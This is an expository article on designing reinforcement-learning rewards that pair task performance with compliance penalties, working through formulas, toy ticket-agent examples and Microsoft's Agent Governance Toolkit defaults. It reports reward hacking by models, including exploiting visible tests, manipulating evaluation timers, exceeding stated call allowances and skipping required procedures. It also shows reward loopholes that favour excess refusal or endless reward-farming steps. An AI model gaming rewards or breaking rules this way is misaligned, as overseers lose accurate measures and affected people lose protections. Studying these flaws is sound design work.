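# Reinforcement-learning rewards that combine task performance with long-term compliance penalties

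## Task rewards, compliance penalties and what makes a reward hierarchical

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. Engineers first used the method for games and robots, and now also use it to teach language models to do office work through software tools. Most of these tasks come with rules. For example, a robot arm should move a part without exceeding its torque limit, and a bank's assistant should file a customer's dispute and also give the legally required notice.

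A common way to train an agent to perform a task and follow rules is to use a reward with two parts. The agent receives a task reward for completing its assigned task and a compliance penalty for breaking a rule set by its designers, operators or regulators. Its behavior depends on the relative size of the two parts, when each one arrives, and how reliably breaches can be detected.

### The decision problem and the two-part reward

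The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can face), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor (explained below). "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information about the past that affects what happens next. If a compliance rule depends on something that happened twenty steps ago, such as whether the customer proved her identity, the state must therefore include a record of it.

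A policy is the agent's way of choosing. It gives, for each state, a probability for each action, and training consists of changing those probabilities. The target of training is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one complete run at the task), with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Later rewards count in full when γ = 1, and only the first reward counts when γ = 0. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps late has about 0.37 of the weight it would have if it were immediate. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

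Now add the rule. Let c(s, a) be the compliance cost of taking action a in state s, say 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The basic layered reward is

r_λ(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)

where r is the task reward and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much a breach costs in units of task reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, reach this same formula from a different starting point, a problem in which the cost must stay under a stated limit, and they read λ as the "price" of a violation.

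Adding a penalty term to a task reward is common practice. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) give the examples of penalising a robot for extremely large torques or for carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. They add that designers find it hard to anticipate where along a path the crucial action will come. For a language agent, *MAGE* (2026) defines a reward of 10 for winning a game or completing a task and −10 for failing, with a penalty of 0.5 for invalid actions and a length penalty that rises from 0 to 1 once a response passes half the permitted length.

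In a made-up example, a support agent, which is a language model with access to a company's help-desk software, closes customer tickets. The company requires an identity check before the agent touches an account. The agent closes 90% of tickets when it skips the check but only 70% when it does the check, because some genuine customers cannot find their code and give up. If the reward is 1 for a closed ticket and 0 for an open one, the expected task reward is 0.9 without the check and 0.7 with it, so skipping gains 0.2. In the basic version of the example, every skipped check is detected immediately and incurs a penalty of λ. The expected return per ticket is then 0.7 for a policy that always checks and 0.9 − λ for a policy that never does.

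### Rules that an outcome reward cannot teach

A compliance penalty is useful when the task reward alone doesn't teach an agent to follow the rules. An agent rewarded for good results might learn the rules without a penalty, since rules usually exist for a reason.

If the ticket agent faces no penalty and does the check with probability p, its expected task reward is 0.7p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.2p. Reducing p raises this reward, so training on closed tickets teaches the agent to skip the check. This happens even when closed tickets are counted correctly.

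Suppose instead that the agent closes 80% of tickets either way. Its expected task reward is 0.8 whatever p is, and training exerts no pull in either direction. If the agent happened to check at the start, it may go on checking, or the habit may drift away as a side effect of learning something else. An outcome reward teaches the rule only where a breach lowers success, for instance because the help-desk software refuses to close a ticket without a completed check. (In that case the software is enforcing the rule and the penalty has little left to do.)

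In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call rules of this sort "outcome-neutral". Their examples come from agents that make phone calls for people, and include not repeatedly calling someone who does not answer, respecting business hours and completing the required authentication. They use the term both for rules that have no effect on success and for rules that agents can break to improve their chance of success. It seems better to separate the two, because the outcome reward gives no information about following the first kind and trains the agent to break the second. Li and Shi, one of whom works for a company that builds such phone agents, trained small language models on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. With the outcome reward alone, the models learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

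Stating a rule in a language model's instructions does not ensure that the model will follow it when the reward measures only task performance. In one environment from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), the agent completes computing jobs with local resources and calls to an outside service, and the instructions state how many calls it may make. Calls beyond the allowance still go through and produce more real work. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on task reward alone, with the allowance stated throughout. The share of attempts containing a violation rose from 27.1% before training to 75.0% after it, while verified work rose from 0.675 to 0.908 on his scale. The untrained and the trained model both reached the minimum goal in all 48 attempts, so the agent did not have to exceed the allowance to reach that goal, but the extra calls increased its reward.

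In a further run, only a quarter of the training tasks let the model earn more reward by breaking a rule. After 128 updates, it still broke the rule in 97.9% of its attempts at the restricted tasks. This result comes from a single-author preprint that tested one small model in environments designed to reward violations, so it gives little indication of how often real training data contain such conflicts. It does show that stating a rule is not enough to ensure that a model follows it when the reward favors breaking it.

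*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents break rules in runs that score well on outcome, using realistic work. It contains 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated domains, including banking, insurance and healthcare, and grades each run separately on the final business state and on procedure. In one case, similar to the ticket example, two agents file the same bank dispute, but only one tells the customer that she must confirm it in writing, a notice that a US banking regulation requires the bank to give in that situation. The two final records are identical. Across seven models and 840 runs, 69.3% passed on outcome but only 13.8% passed on both outcome and procedure, so 80.1% of the runs that passed on outcome failed on procedure.

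That figure depends on strict grading, because a single failed item means failing the whole procedural assessment, and Yu and colleagues say that failing their benchmark does not establish illegality. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a similar method to re-examine the successes of three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks, and found violations in 27% to 78% of them. They used GPT-5 as the judge, and it was also one of the three models tested.

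The two groups' numbers show how often a compliant run and a non-compliant run would receive the same reward if a developer trained on the benchmark's outcome score. They do not show that outcome rewards cause violations, because neither group trained a model.

### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Writers call two-part rewards "layered" or "hierarchical" and mean quite different things by it.

Some use "hierarchical" to mean ranked by priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this ranking exactly. The agent maximises its expected return on a first reward function, then chooses among the policies that achieve this maximum to maximise its expected return on a second, and so on down the list. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share the first. If the identity rule ranks first for the ticket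 agent, closing more tickets can't make up for skipping a check.

The formula r − λc does not have this property. It puts task performance and rule compliance on a single scale (scalarisation), so a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for a breach. With *MAGE*'s numbers, a win that includes an invalid action is worth 9.5, while a loss with only valid actions is worth −10. *MAGE*'s designers presumably intended this, since the penalty is there to discourage malformed moves, but the same trade-off would suit a legal duty poorly.

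A reward can also be called lexicographic without strictly ranking its objectives. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to write research proposals, describes lexicographic reinforcement learning as a "strict hierarchy", traces it to work by Gábor and colleagues in 1998, and adopts a reward under that name. A judge marks each proposal on nine yes-or-no items, five of them primary. If the proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items met; otherwise, its reward is the number of all items met. This reward does not put the primary items first, because a proposal that meets three of them and all four secondary items earns 7, while a proposal that meets all five primary items earns 5.

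For other writers, the hierarchy is one of time scales. In Li and Shi's method, a rule engine examines every action and penalizes each offending one, while the outcome reward arrives only at the end. An audit reverses this order, since the agent receives its task reward when the ticket closes today and a reviewer discovers the missing check next month. Rules also differ in time scale. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish limits that must hold at every step, such as a car's minimum distance from an obstacle, from limits on a cost added up over the whole run.

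The designer also chooses how far into the future the return extends, which determines what the agent can learn about, though not which objective matters more. Lambert and colleagues point out that a vehicle told to minimise travel time will behave very differently depending on whether its task is to stay in a lane, cross a contested intersection or route across a city, and that costs beyond the chosen horizon fall on someone else. A penalty that occurs after the episode ends is not included in the return, however large its λ.

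The remaining meaning concerns the agent's structure. Specialists use "hierarchical reinforcement learning" for methods in which one agent has several decision levels. An upper level picks subgoals and keeps each for a while, and a lower level picks the actions to carry them out. The designer must then decide which level to penalize for a breach. For example, the support agent might have a planner that allots two minutes to each ticket and an executor that operates the tools. If the executor skips the identity check because two minutes is too short, penalizing only the executor gives the planner no incentive to allot more time.

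These properties vary independently. For example, a design can rank the rule above the task, penalize breaches immediately, and have only one decision level. Readers therefore learn little about a design from the term "hierarchical reward" alone.

The compliance term is sometimes called a "governance penalty", an even looser phrase with no established technical meaning. Writers on reinforcement learning often use "governance" to mean something outside the reward. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, for example, uses the word for legal points of entry and for documentation, in particular "Reward Reports" that record what a system optimises and how that changes over time.

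Technical work on rules in training goes under other names. In constrained (or safe) reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on each cost. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the reward as a list, with one entry per objective, and the designer decides which trade-offs between the entries are acceptable. In the lexicographic branch, she ranks the objectives. Norm-guided reinforcement learning starts from rules written as obligations and prohibitions, and steers the agent according to whether it follows them. The choice of algorithm cannot make up for a designer's inability to specify the limit, trade-off or ranking she wants.

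### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective r*, which developers care about, from the proxy r̃, which they train on because they cannot observe r* directly. Reward hacking occurs when training systematically shifts the agent towards behaviour that scores well on r̃ while r* gets worse.

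The textbook example of a faulty task reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used these points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes this to the intermediate rewards for hitting targets, which were meant to help the agent get round the course but changed which behaviour was optimal.

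Language models provide more recent examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists models that exploited visible test cases, used cached answers or manipulated an evaluation's timer. It also reports that the rate of exploits on one benchmark was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a sibling model with further reinforcement learning. The survey calls this suggestive, which seems right for a single pair of models.

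By this definition, the ticket agent is hacking its reward when it skips the identity check, because the company wanted tickets closed for verified customers but rewarded every closed ticket. Adding λc brings the measured reward closer to what the company wants, which is the only reason to include the penalty. But c is also a measurement, and it can fail to track compliance just as the ticket count failed to track what the company wanted.

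A mathematical result gives reason to expect some gap to remain after any such repair. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines a pair of reward functions as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return on one while lowering it on the other. If the agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only when one of the functions is constant, meaning that it ranks all policies equally. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

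## Formulas for combining task reward and penalties

The formula r − λc subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the task reward r for each of c violations. Designers also scale the penalty by severity, add a bonus for a run without violations, set a minimum and maximum for the total, discount the task reward, withhold it until a condition holds, or end the episode after a serious violation. These formulas differ mainly in how much one more violation lowers the reward. In several of them, another violation can leave the reward unchanged, and occasionally it raises the reward.

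### Additive penalties

Summed over a run, the additive penalty gives

R = r − λn

where r is now the task reward for the whole run and n is the number of violations. Every violation costs λ, however much the agent has earned and however often it has already broken the rule. The agent can therefore pay for violations with more work. If opening a restricted customer database costs 5 but helps the ticket agent close six extra tickets worth 1 each, opening it raises the reward by 1.

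Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, use an additive reward to train AgentWarden, a system that decides which tools an AI agent may see for each type of task. The reward is

R = 1.0·U − 0.3·C − 5.0·P

where U is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the share of permitted tools that the agent did not use, and P is the number of tool calls that a safety filter blocked. One blocked call therefore cancels five successes. Both of the policies they trained ended up permitting a single tool, a memory search, for every type of task, including writing code.

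The weights alone don't explain this. If the system permits four tools and the agent succeeds using one of them, the reward is 1 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.775. If it permits one tool and the agent uses it but fails, the reward is 0. Sidik and Rokach blame their simulator, which assumed that an agent uses a fixed fraction of the tools it receives. Presumably, success in the simulator depended too little on having the right tools. Their software now checks for this collapse and switches to hand-written rules when it occurs.

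Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, proposes a test harness for agents that answer questions about financial regulation. The harness contains a "constitution", a list of 16 principles drawn from the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and its reward is

R = w_v·R_v + w_c·R_c − λ·1[guardrail violation]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. R_v averages four checks: whether the cited provisions exist, whether the answer overlaps with its sources, whether it follows the required format, and whether the agent passed the question to a human exactly when it should have. R_c is a judge's grade against the principles, with 1.0 for "yes", 0.6 for "partial" and 0.3 for "no".

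Because the penalty is a single fixed amount, a second guardrail violation in the same run does not lower the reward any further. The averaging in R_v is also lenient, since an agent that answers a question it should have passed to a human can still score 0.75 by doing well on the other three checks.

Sarkar gives no values for the weights, and the experiments can't show whether the formula works. With eight test questions, the untrained model's success rate was 0.25 in one run and 0.12 in a nominally identical one. The same kind of training appeared to make the agent worse at deferring to humans in one run and better in the other.

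### Severity tiers

A designer who thinks some violations are worse than others can give each severity level k its own price p_k:

R = r − Σ p_k·n_k

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks AI agents' actions against rules, has a module that combines task reward and penalties for reinforcement learning. Microsoft's *Agent Lightning Fast-Path* (2025), a draft specification, sets default penalties of 100 for critical violations, 50 for high-severity ones, 10 for medium and 1 for low. The default task reward is 1 if the run completes without a fatal error and 0 if it doesn't, though developers can supply their own measure of success.

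The Toolkit combines most of the forms in this section, and its published defaults let us calculate the reward for each kind of run. The calculations below are arithmetic on those defaults, not observations of trained agents. Microsoft reports no training results in the specification or its two accompanying documents. *ADR-0024*, which records the design decision, lists "Agents learn that policy violations are costly" among the consequences but gives no data. *Tutorial 15 — RL Training Governance* includes figures such as a violation rate of 0.0153 in its code comments, but these look like sample output.

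Penalty tiers set how much each violation counts relative to the others. With the default penalties, one critical violation counts as much as two high, ten medium or a hundred low ones. A designer who believes that no number of formatting slips is as bad as deleting a customer database can't express that with a fixed penalty for each tier.

Tiered penalties also depend on whoever assigns the severity labels. Microsoft requires the software to apply the medium penalty when it doesn't recognise a label, so a critical violation with a misspelt label receives a penalty of 10 instead of 100.

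### A bonus for a clean run

The Toolkit also adds 5 to the reward of any run without violations. In general form:

R = r − Σ p_k·n_k + b·1[n = 0]

A clean success then earns 6 and a clean failure earns 5. A success with one low violation earns 0, because the agent loses the bonus and the penalty cancels the task reward. The first low violation therefore lowers the total reward by 6, although its penalty is only 1, and the second lowers it by 1 more.

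Since b·1[n = 0] equals b − b·1[n ≥ 1], the bonus is equivalent to a constant reward of b for every run plus an extra penalty of b for the first violation. When each run receives one reward, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so only the extra penalty matters. It reduces the relative difference between tiers. The total penalty is 15 for a first medium violation and 6 for a first low one, a ratio of 2.5, while the ratio of the listed penalties is 10.

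An agent that does nothing also receives the bonus, as long as doing nothing breaks no rule. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and leads to one low-severity violation with probability q. Its expected reward is p + 5 − 6q, compared with 5 for failing without a violation, so the attempt is worthwhile only if p is greater than 6q. For a critical violation, the condition is p > 105q. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would get a higher expected reward by refusing any task with more than about a 0.76% risk of a critical violation. That much caution might be right for work on a hospital's records, but it seems excessive for a training sandbox where the agent can't do real damage.

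### Floors and ceilings

Engineers often limit rewards so that one extreme value does not dominate training. If x is the total before the limits apply, L the floor and U the ceiling, then

R = min(U, max(L, x))

The Toolkit sets L at −100 and U at 100. A success with one critical violation scores 1 − 100 = −99. A second critical violation would bring the total to −199, but the floor raises it to −100, so the second violation lowers the reward by only 1 and a third doesn't change it. If the run fails, the first critical violation brings the total to −100, and later ones have no effect. Once an agent has wrongly deleted one database table, further violations in that run can barely lower its reward.

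The floor can also cancel a designer's attempt to be stricter. For early training, Microsoft suggests a "conservative" configuration that doubles the critical penalty to 200 and the high penalty to 100 but leaves the floor at −100. A success with one critical violation then earns −100 instead of −99, so doubling the penalty lowers the reward by only 1. A success with one high violation earns −99, only 1 more than a success with one critical violation, even though critical is the more serious tier. The configuration would need at least a lower floor to have its intended effect. The tutorial also shows how to switch the limits off.

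The ceiling has no effect under the defaults, because the maximum reward for a run is 6. It matters if a developer supplies a larger task reward. With a task reward of 200, a clean success totals 205 and a success with one critical violation totals 100. The ceiling reduces the clean run to 100 as well, so the critical violation makes no difference to the final reward.

### Multiplicative discounts

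Instead of subtracting a penalty, a designer can multiply the task reward by a factor m between 0 and 1 whenever the agent breaks a rule:

R = m·r if n ≥ 1, and R = r otherwise

Multiplying the task reward r by a factor m when the agent breaks a rule makes the penalty scale with r, so the designer does not have to set a penalty in units of task reward. However, the penalty is then (1 − m)·r. If the attempt fails, r is 0 and so is the penalty, which means an agent that expects to fail has no reason to follow the rule.

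The Toolkit offers this as an alternative mode with m = 0.5. In that mode it ignores both the severity and the number of violations, so a successful run earns 0.5 whether it contains one low violation or ten critical ones. It still pays the bonus of 5 for clean runs, which gives the following rewards:

| Run | Additive mode | Multiplicative mode |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no violations | 6 | 6 |
| Failure, no violations | 5 | 5 |
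| Success, one low violation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Success, ten low violations | −9 | 0.5 |
| Success, one critical violation | −99 | 0.5 |
| Success, two critical violations | −100 | 0.5 |
| Failure, one critical violation | −100 | 0 |

Multiplication can reward violations when the task reward is negative, since halving a negative number makes it larger. A task reward of −20 becomes −10 if the agent breaks a rule, but only −15 if the agent complies and receives the bonus, so the violation gains the agent 5. The break-even point is a task reward of −10, which is what *MAGE* gives for a lost game, so a loss with no violations and a loss with many would both earn −5.

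### Ending the episode

The Toolkit also includes an environment that gives the agent a reward after each step. By default, the agent receives 1 for a successful step, loses 0.1 on every step, and receives a bonus of 10 for a successful step without violations. The reward for a successful step without violations is therefore 1 − 0.1 + 10 = 10.9.

In Microsoft's description, an episode ends only when the agent commits a critical violation or reaches the limit of 100 steps. An agent that finishes its task at step 5 can therefore keep earning 10.9 per step for harmless actions, such as repeating a read-only database query. Ten clean steps earn 109 and a hundred earn 1,090. The penalty of 0.1 per step, meant to encourage efficiency, is far too small to change this. Discounting doesn't remove the effect either. With γ = 0.99, a hundred clean steps are still worth about 691.

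The penalties also differ from those in the reward for whole runs. The environment subtracts 10 for either a low or a medium violation, while the whole-run reward subtracts 1 for a low one. A developer who switches between the two without adjusting the settings therefore changes the relative penalties for violations.

Ending the episode after a grave violation adds a hidden penalty, which is whatever the agent would have earned in the remaining steps. If the violation happens at step k, its full cost is

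cost = loss at step k + value of the steps that no longer happen

If an agent's other steps are all clean and successful, and the offending action itself returns a result, a critical violation changes the reward for that step from 10.9 to −99.1, a loss of 110. At step 1, the agent also loses the remaining 99 steps, worth 1,079.1, for a total loss of 1,189.1. At step 100, no steps remain, so the total loss is 110. The same violation therefore reduces total reward by almost eleven times as much at the start of an episode as at the end, though the harm to a customer would presumably be the same.

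Ending the episode can also benefit the agent. An agent that fails and commits a medium violation at every step receives −10.1 per step. If ten or more steps remain, it loses less by failing with a critical violation, which gives −100.1 and ends the episode.

The environment can penalize only the violations it receives. In some configurations, it must query the rule checker for violations after every action. If a query fails, Microsoft says the environment should log the error and continue with zero violations for that step. A successful step with a critical violation then earns 10.9 instead of −99.1, and the episode continues.

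This seems inconsistent with the same draft's requirement that all failures be "fail-closed", meaning that the software should default to the safe option when something breaks. Microsoft does warn that a compromised rule checker could hide violations and let unsafe actions earn the clean bonus, and it recommends comparing the results with a separate audit log. An ordinary software fault would have the same effect on the reward.

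A developer might not notice such problems from the summary statistics. The environment counts an episode as successful if it contains at least one clean, successful step, so an episode with a clean, successful first step and a critical violation at the second counts as a success. The specification also updates the running total before adding the clean-step bonus, so code that follows this order would record a total of 90 for a hundred clean steps in which the agent earned 1,090.

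### Gates

A gate pays no task reward unless a condition holds:

R = r·1[condition holds]

This is a multiplicative discount with m = 0. If the ticket agent gets no reward for a ticket it closes without the identity check, it cannot increase its total reward by skipping the check, however many more tickets it closes that way. The additive form could not guarantee this.

The drawback of this guarantee is that every run that fails the gate gets the same reward, whether the violation was trivial or disastrous and whether the agent nearly complied or didn't try. If the agent rarely meets the condition, it also has few rewarded attempts to learn from. In *CXBench*, a gate that required a pass on both outcome and procedure would have rewarded only about one run in seven.

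Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, combines a gate with a separate penalty:

R = P_scope·Σ λᵢRᵢ + P_sev

Madan used it to train a 1-billion-parameter language model as a medical information assistant. The Rᵢ are a judge model's grades for safety, staying within the assistant's medical role, and helpfulness. P_scope, the gate, is either 0 or 1 in the formula, but the implementation also uses 0.5 and 0.3. For instance, it multiplies the score by 0.3 if the assistant answers a clinical question with loosely related material, and by 0 if it answers with financial advice. P_sev subtracts 1 for a major violation and 0.5 for a minor one.

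Placing P_sev outside the product partly solves the problem that a gate of 0 gives every response the same reward. When P_scope is 0, a harmless digression can still earn more than a dangerous one. But some odd ties remain. For example, a perfect in-scope answer with a major violation earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an entirely out-of-scope answer with no severity penalty.

After training, the share of answers in which the model went outside the scope of its role fell from 34% to 4% on 100 test scenarios. These were graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not the training judge. Helpfulness fell by 7.4% when scored by Claude but rose by 7.8% when scored by Gemini, the judge used in training. These results come from the best of 15 checkpoints as ranked by Claude, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

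They provide little evidence about the gate itself. When Madan trained a version without the gate and the severity penalties, it scored only 1.4% lower overall than a typical full version when graded by Claude and 0.6% lower when graded by Gemini. This is probably because one of the Rᵢ is already a grade for scope, so the model could learn from the judge's grades most of what it would have learned from the penalties.

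Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) test gating more clearly in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, though their gate works in the opposite direction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software repositories over many turns. The outcome reward was −2 if the model never submitted a fix, −1 if it submitted an empty one, 0 if the fix failed the tests and 10 if it passed. Each turn could also earn up to 0.4 for correct formatting, an error-free tool call and choosing a useful tool.

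When the researchers added these rewards together, the share of attempts in which the model submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training updates, while the total reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat a text search until it ran out of turns. This is unsurprising, because five well-formed turns earn a reward of 2, enough to offset the penalty for never submitting, and the model almost never earned the reward of 10 for a working fix.

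With the gate, the small step rewards counted only if the model submitted a fix that changed something. This stopped the model from collecting them indefinitely without submitting. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 updates, then fell to 80.6% after 100, but the share of bugs the model fixed stayed at 0.2%.

Sun and colleagues also varied the outcome needed to open the gate. When any outcome was enough, training collapsed as it had without a gate. When the gate required a working fix, submissions and edits improved more slowly than when it required only a submission of any kind. A compliance gate would require following the rule instead of reaching an outcome, and it would grant the task reward instead of the step rewards. Choosing how strict to make it would raise the same difficulty, because an agent that almost never opens the gate learns very little from it.

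The published formula cancels the step rewards when the outcome reward is less than or equal to the threshold of 0. Taken literally, this would also cancel them for a fix that fails the tests, since it earns exactly 0. To match the paper's description of the method, the condition should be "less than".

### Earlier formulas for safety and helpfulness

Meta faced a similar problem when it trained its chat model Llama 2 (2023) to be both helpful and safe. It trained one model to score safety and another to score helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as safety-related or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On an unmarked prompt, the reward for an answer with a safety score of 0.16 therefore depended only on how helpful it was. Meta dropped this approach for Llama 3 (2024), which it trained on selected answers and on pairs of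 better and worse answers instead of on a combined score.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) were additive. A language model checked each answer against short statements, such as that it contained an apology or judged the user, and the total reward was an ordinary helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of the results. OpenAI later moved to deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering.

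For GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI introduced "safe completions", whose reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. This multiplicative discount avoids two of the problems in the Toolkit's version. The safety score can take any value between 0 and 1, so a worse violation can lead to a larger discount. The helpfulness score is never negative, so the multiplication can't raise the reward for an unsafe answer.

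## What a fixed penalty weight does to behaviour

A fixed penalty weight subtracts a set amount of reward each time the agent breaks the rule. In the ticket example, skipping the identity check adds 0.2 to the expected task reward and subtracts λ. An agent that maximises its return therefore skips the check when λ is below 0.2 and performs it when λ is above 0.2.

### The price of a violation

If the agent performs the check with probability p, its expected return per ticket is

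0.7p + (0.9 − λ)(1 − p) = 0.9 − λ + p(λ − 0.2)

The return is linear in p, so the best value of p is at one end of its range. At λ = 0.19 the best policy skips every check, and at λ = 0.21 it skips none. At exactly 0.2, every value of p gives the same return. A company that would accept skipped checks on 5% of tickets can't get that result by choosing λ.

Training doesn't always reach the best policy, and it is slow near the threshold. At λ = 0.21, always checking beats never checking by only 0.01 per ticket, while each ticket's outcome is either 0 or 1. The agent would need about 12,000 tickets under each policy before that difference exceeded two standard errors. If the developer stops training earlier, the agent might be checking 60% of tickets, and the developer could easily mistake that for a stable compromise.

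The jump also becomes less abrupt when tickets differ. Suppose skipping the check gains 0.5 on tickets from customers who have lost access to their email, and 0.05 on all others. At λ = 0.2, the agent skips the check only for the first group. With many kinds of ticket, the violation rate falls in small steps as λ rises, so the curve looks smooth.

However, the violations that remain are the ones that add the most reward. For an identity check, they occur on the tickets where callers most often fail, and impostors are presumably over-represented among those callers. A violation rate of 5% could still let through most of the fraud.

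### Compromises that no weight selects

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Every policy on the front is a compromise that somebody might reasonably want, but a weighted sum can't select all of them.

Suppose the ticket agent can skip the check, ask a short question such as the customer's date of birth, or run the full check. The company counts skipping the check as a violation of 1 and asking only the short question as a violation of 0.4.

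| Procedure | Share of tickets closed | Violation cost | Return at λ = 0.1 | Return at λ = 0.2 | Return at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Short question | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Full check | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full check, the short question and skipping the check are all Pareto-optimal, but the short question never has the highest return. It beats the full check only if λ is below 0.125, and it beats skipping the check only if λ is above 0.25.

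On a graph with violation cost on the horizontal axis and closed tickets on the vertical axis, the weighted sum selects the first point touched by a line of slope λ lowered from above. The short question lies below the line joining the other two procedures, so the descending line always reaches one of those first. Weighted sums can select only points on the outer, convex edge of the front. Vamplew and colleagues raised this problem for reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts* (2008).

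The agent could do better than the short question by randomising. If it skipped the check on a random 40% of tickets and did the full check on the rest, it would close 78% of tickets at an average violation cost of 0.4. But this doesn't help much with choosing λ. The agent would mix only at λ = 0.2, where every mixture earns 0.7, so the reward doesn't favour 40% over any other proportion.

The company might also think that leaving 40% of accounts unprotected is much worse than asking everyone a short question. If so, a violation score of 0.4 was too high for the short question. Lowering it to 0.2 makes the short question the best procedure for any λ between 0.1875 and 0.25. The company needed a better measure of violations, and searching for a different λ would not have helped.

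The same failure can occur when the choice is continuous. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which a developer picks a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimise the loss, cos x, while keeping the amount of violation, sin x, within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6, with a loss of about 0.87. If the developer replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises cos x + c·sin x, no value of c gives π/6. For any c below 1, the answer is x = π/2, where the loss is 0 and the violation is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is x = 0, where the violation is 0 and the loss is 1.

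If the loss and the constraint are both convex, a suitable penalty coefficient generally exists, although the developer still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that deep learning problems are rarely convex. A developer can't check whether the Pareto front is non-convex near the desired limit without knowing the front there, which requires solving the original constrained problem.

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, the best-known attempt to measure such a trade-off in language agents. It consists of 134 text-based adventure games in which agents earn points for achieving goals, with labels marking power-seeking and harmful acts such as deception. The researchers found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically with the models available in 2023. They also tried to make agents less harmful, for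 example by lowering the estimated value of actions that a separate model predicted to be harmful. Some of these methods improved the trade-off, which suggests that the original agents were not yet on the Pareto front. An agent that isn't on the front can reduce its violations without giving up any task reward, so measurements on a poorly trained agent may overstate how much reward it must give up to comply.

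### Raising the stakes

So far every ticket has been worth 1. If a ticket is worth V, skipping the check gains 0.2V, and the agent skips whenever V exceeds 5λ. With λ = 0.5, it performs the check on tickets worth less than 2.5 and skips it on tickets worth more. A developer who tested the agent only on ordinary tickets would see perfect compliance.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse this problem in a more general model. An agent chooses between a task action, such as sending a document, and a conduct action, such as withholding it. The task stakes u_T measure how strongly the task objective favours sending, and the conduct stakes u_C measure how strongly the rule favours withholding. A "fixed linear policy" takes the task action with probability

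f = σ(θ_T·u_T − θ_C·u_C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The designer chooses the weights θ_T and θ_C in advance. If θ_T is positive, f approaches 1 as the task stakes grow, so high enough stakes can lead the agent to violate even a strict rule. If θ_T is 0, higher stakes can't cause a violation, but the agent never takes the task action more than half the time, so it forgoes gains wherever people usually want the task done.

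Brennan and colleagues borrow a model of evolutionary selection to measure those forgone gains. Many copies of an agent face the same situation, and the environment then rewards the same action for every copy, either the task action or the conduct action. Copies that chose the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear. The model assumes that situations and rewards are independent from one generation to the next, that the agents can't influence which action is rewarded, and that the population is large enough for its shares to be exact.

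Under these assumptions, the population grows fastest when the share of copies doing the task matches how often humans reward it. If humans reward the task 80% of the time and conduct the other 20%, the best split is 80 to 20. A single copy would earn a reward more often by always doing the task, but a population of such copies would die out the first time humans rewarded conduct.

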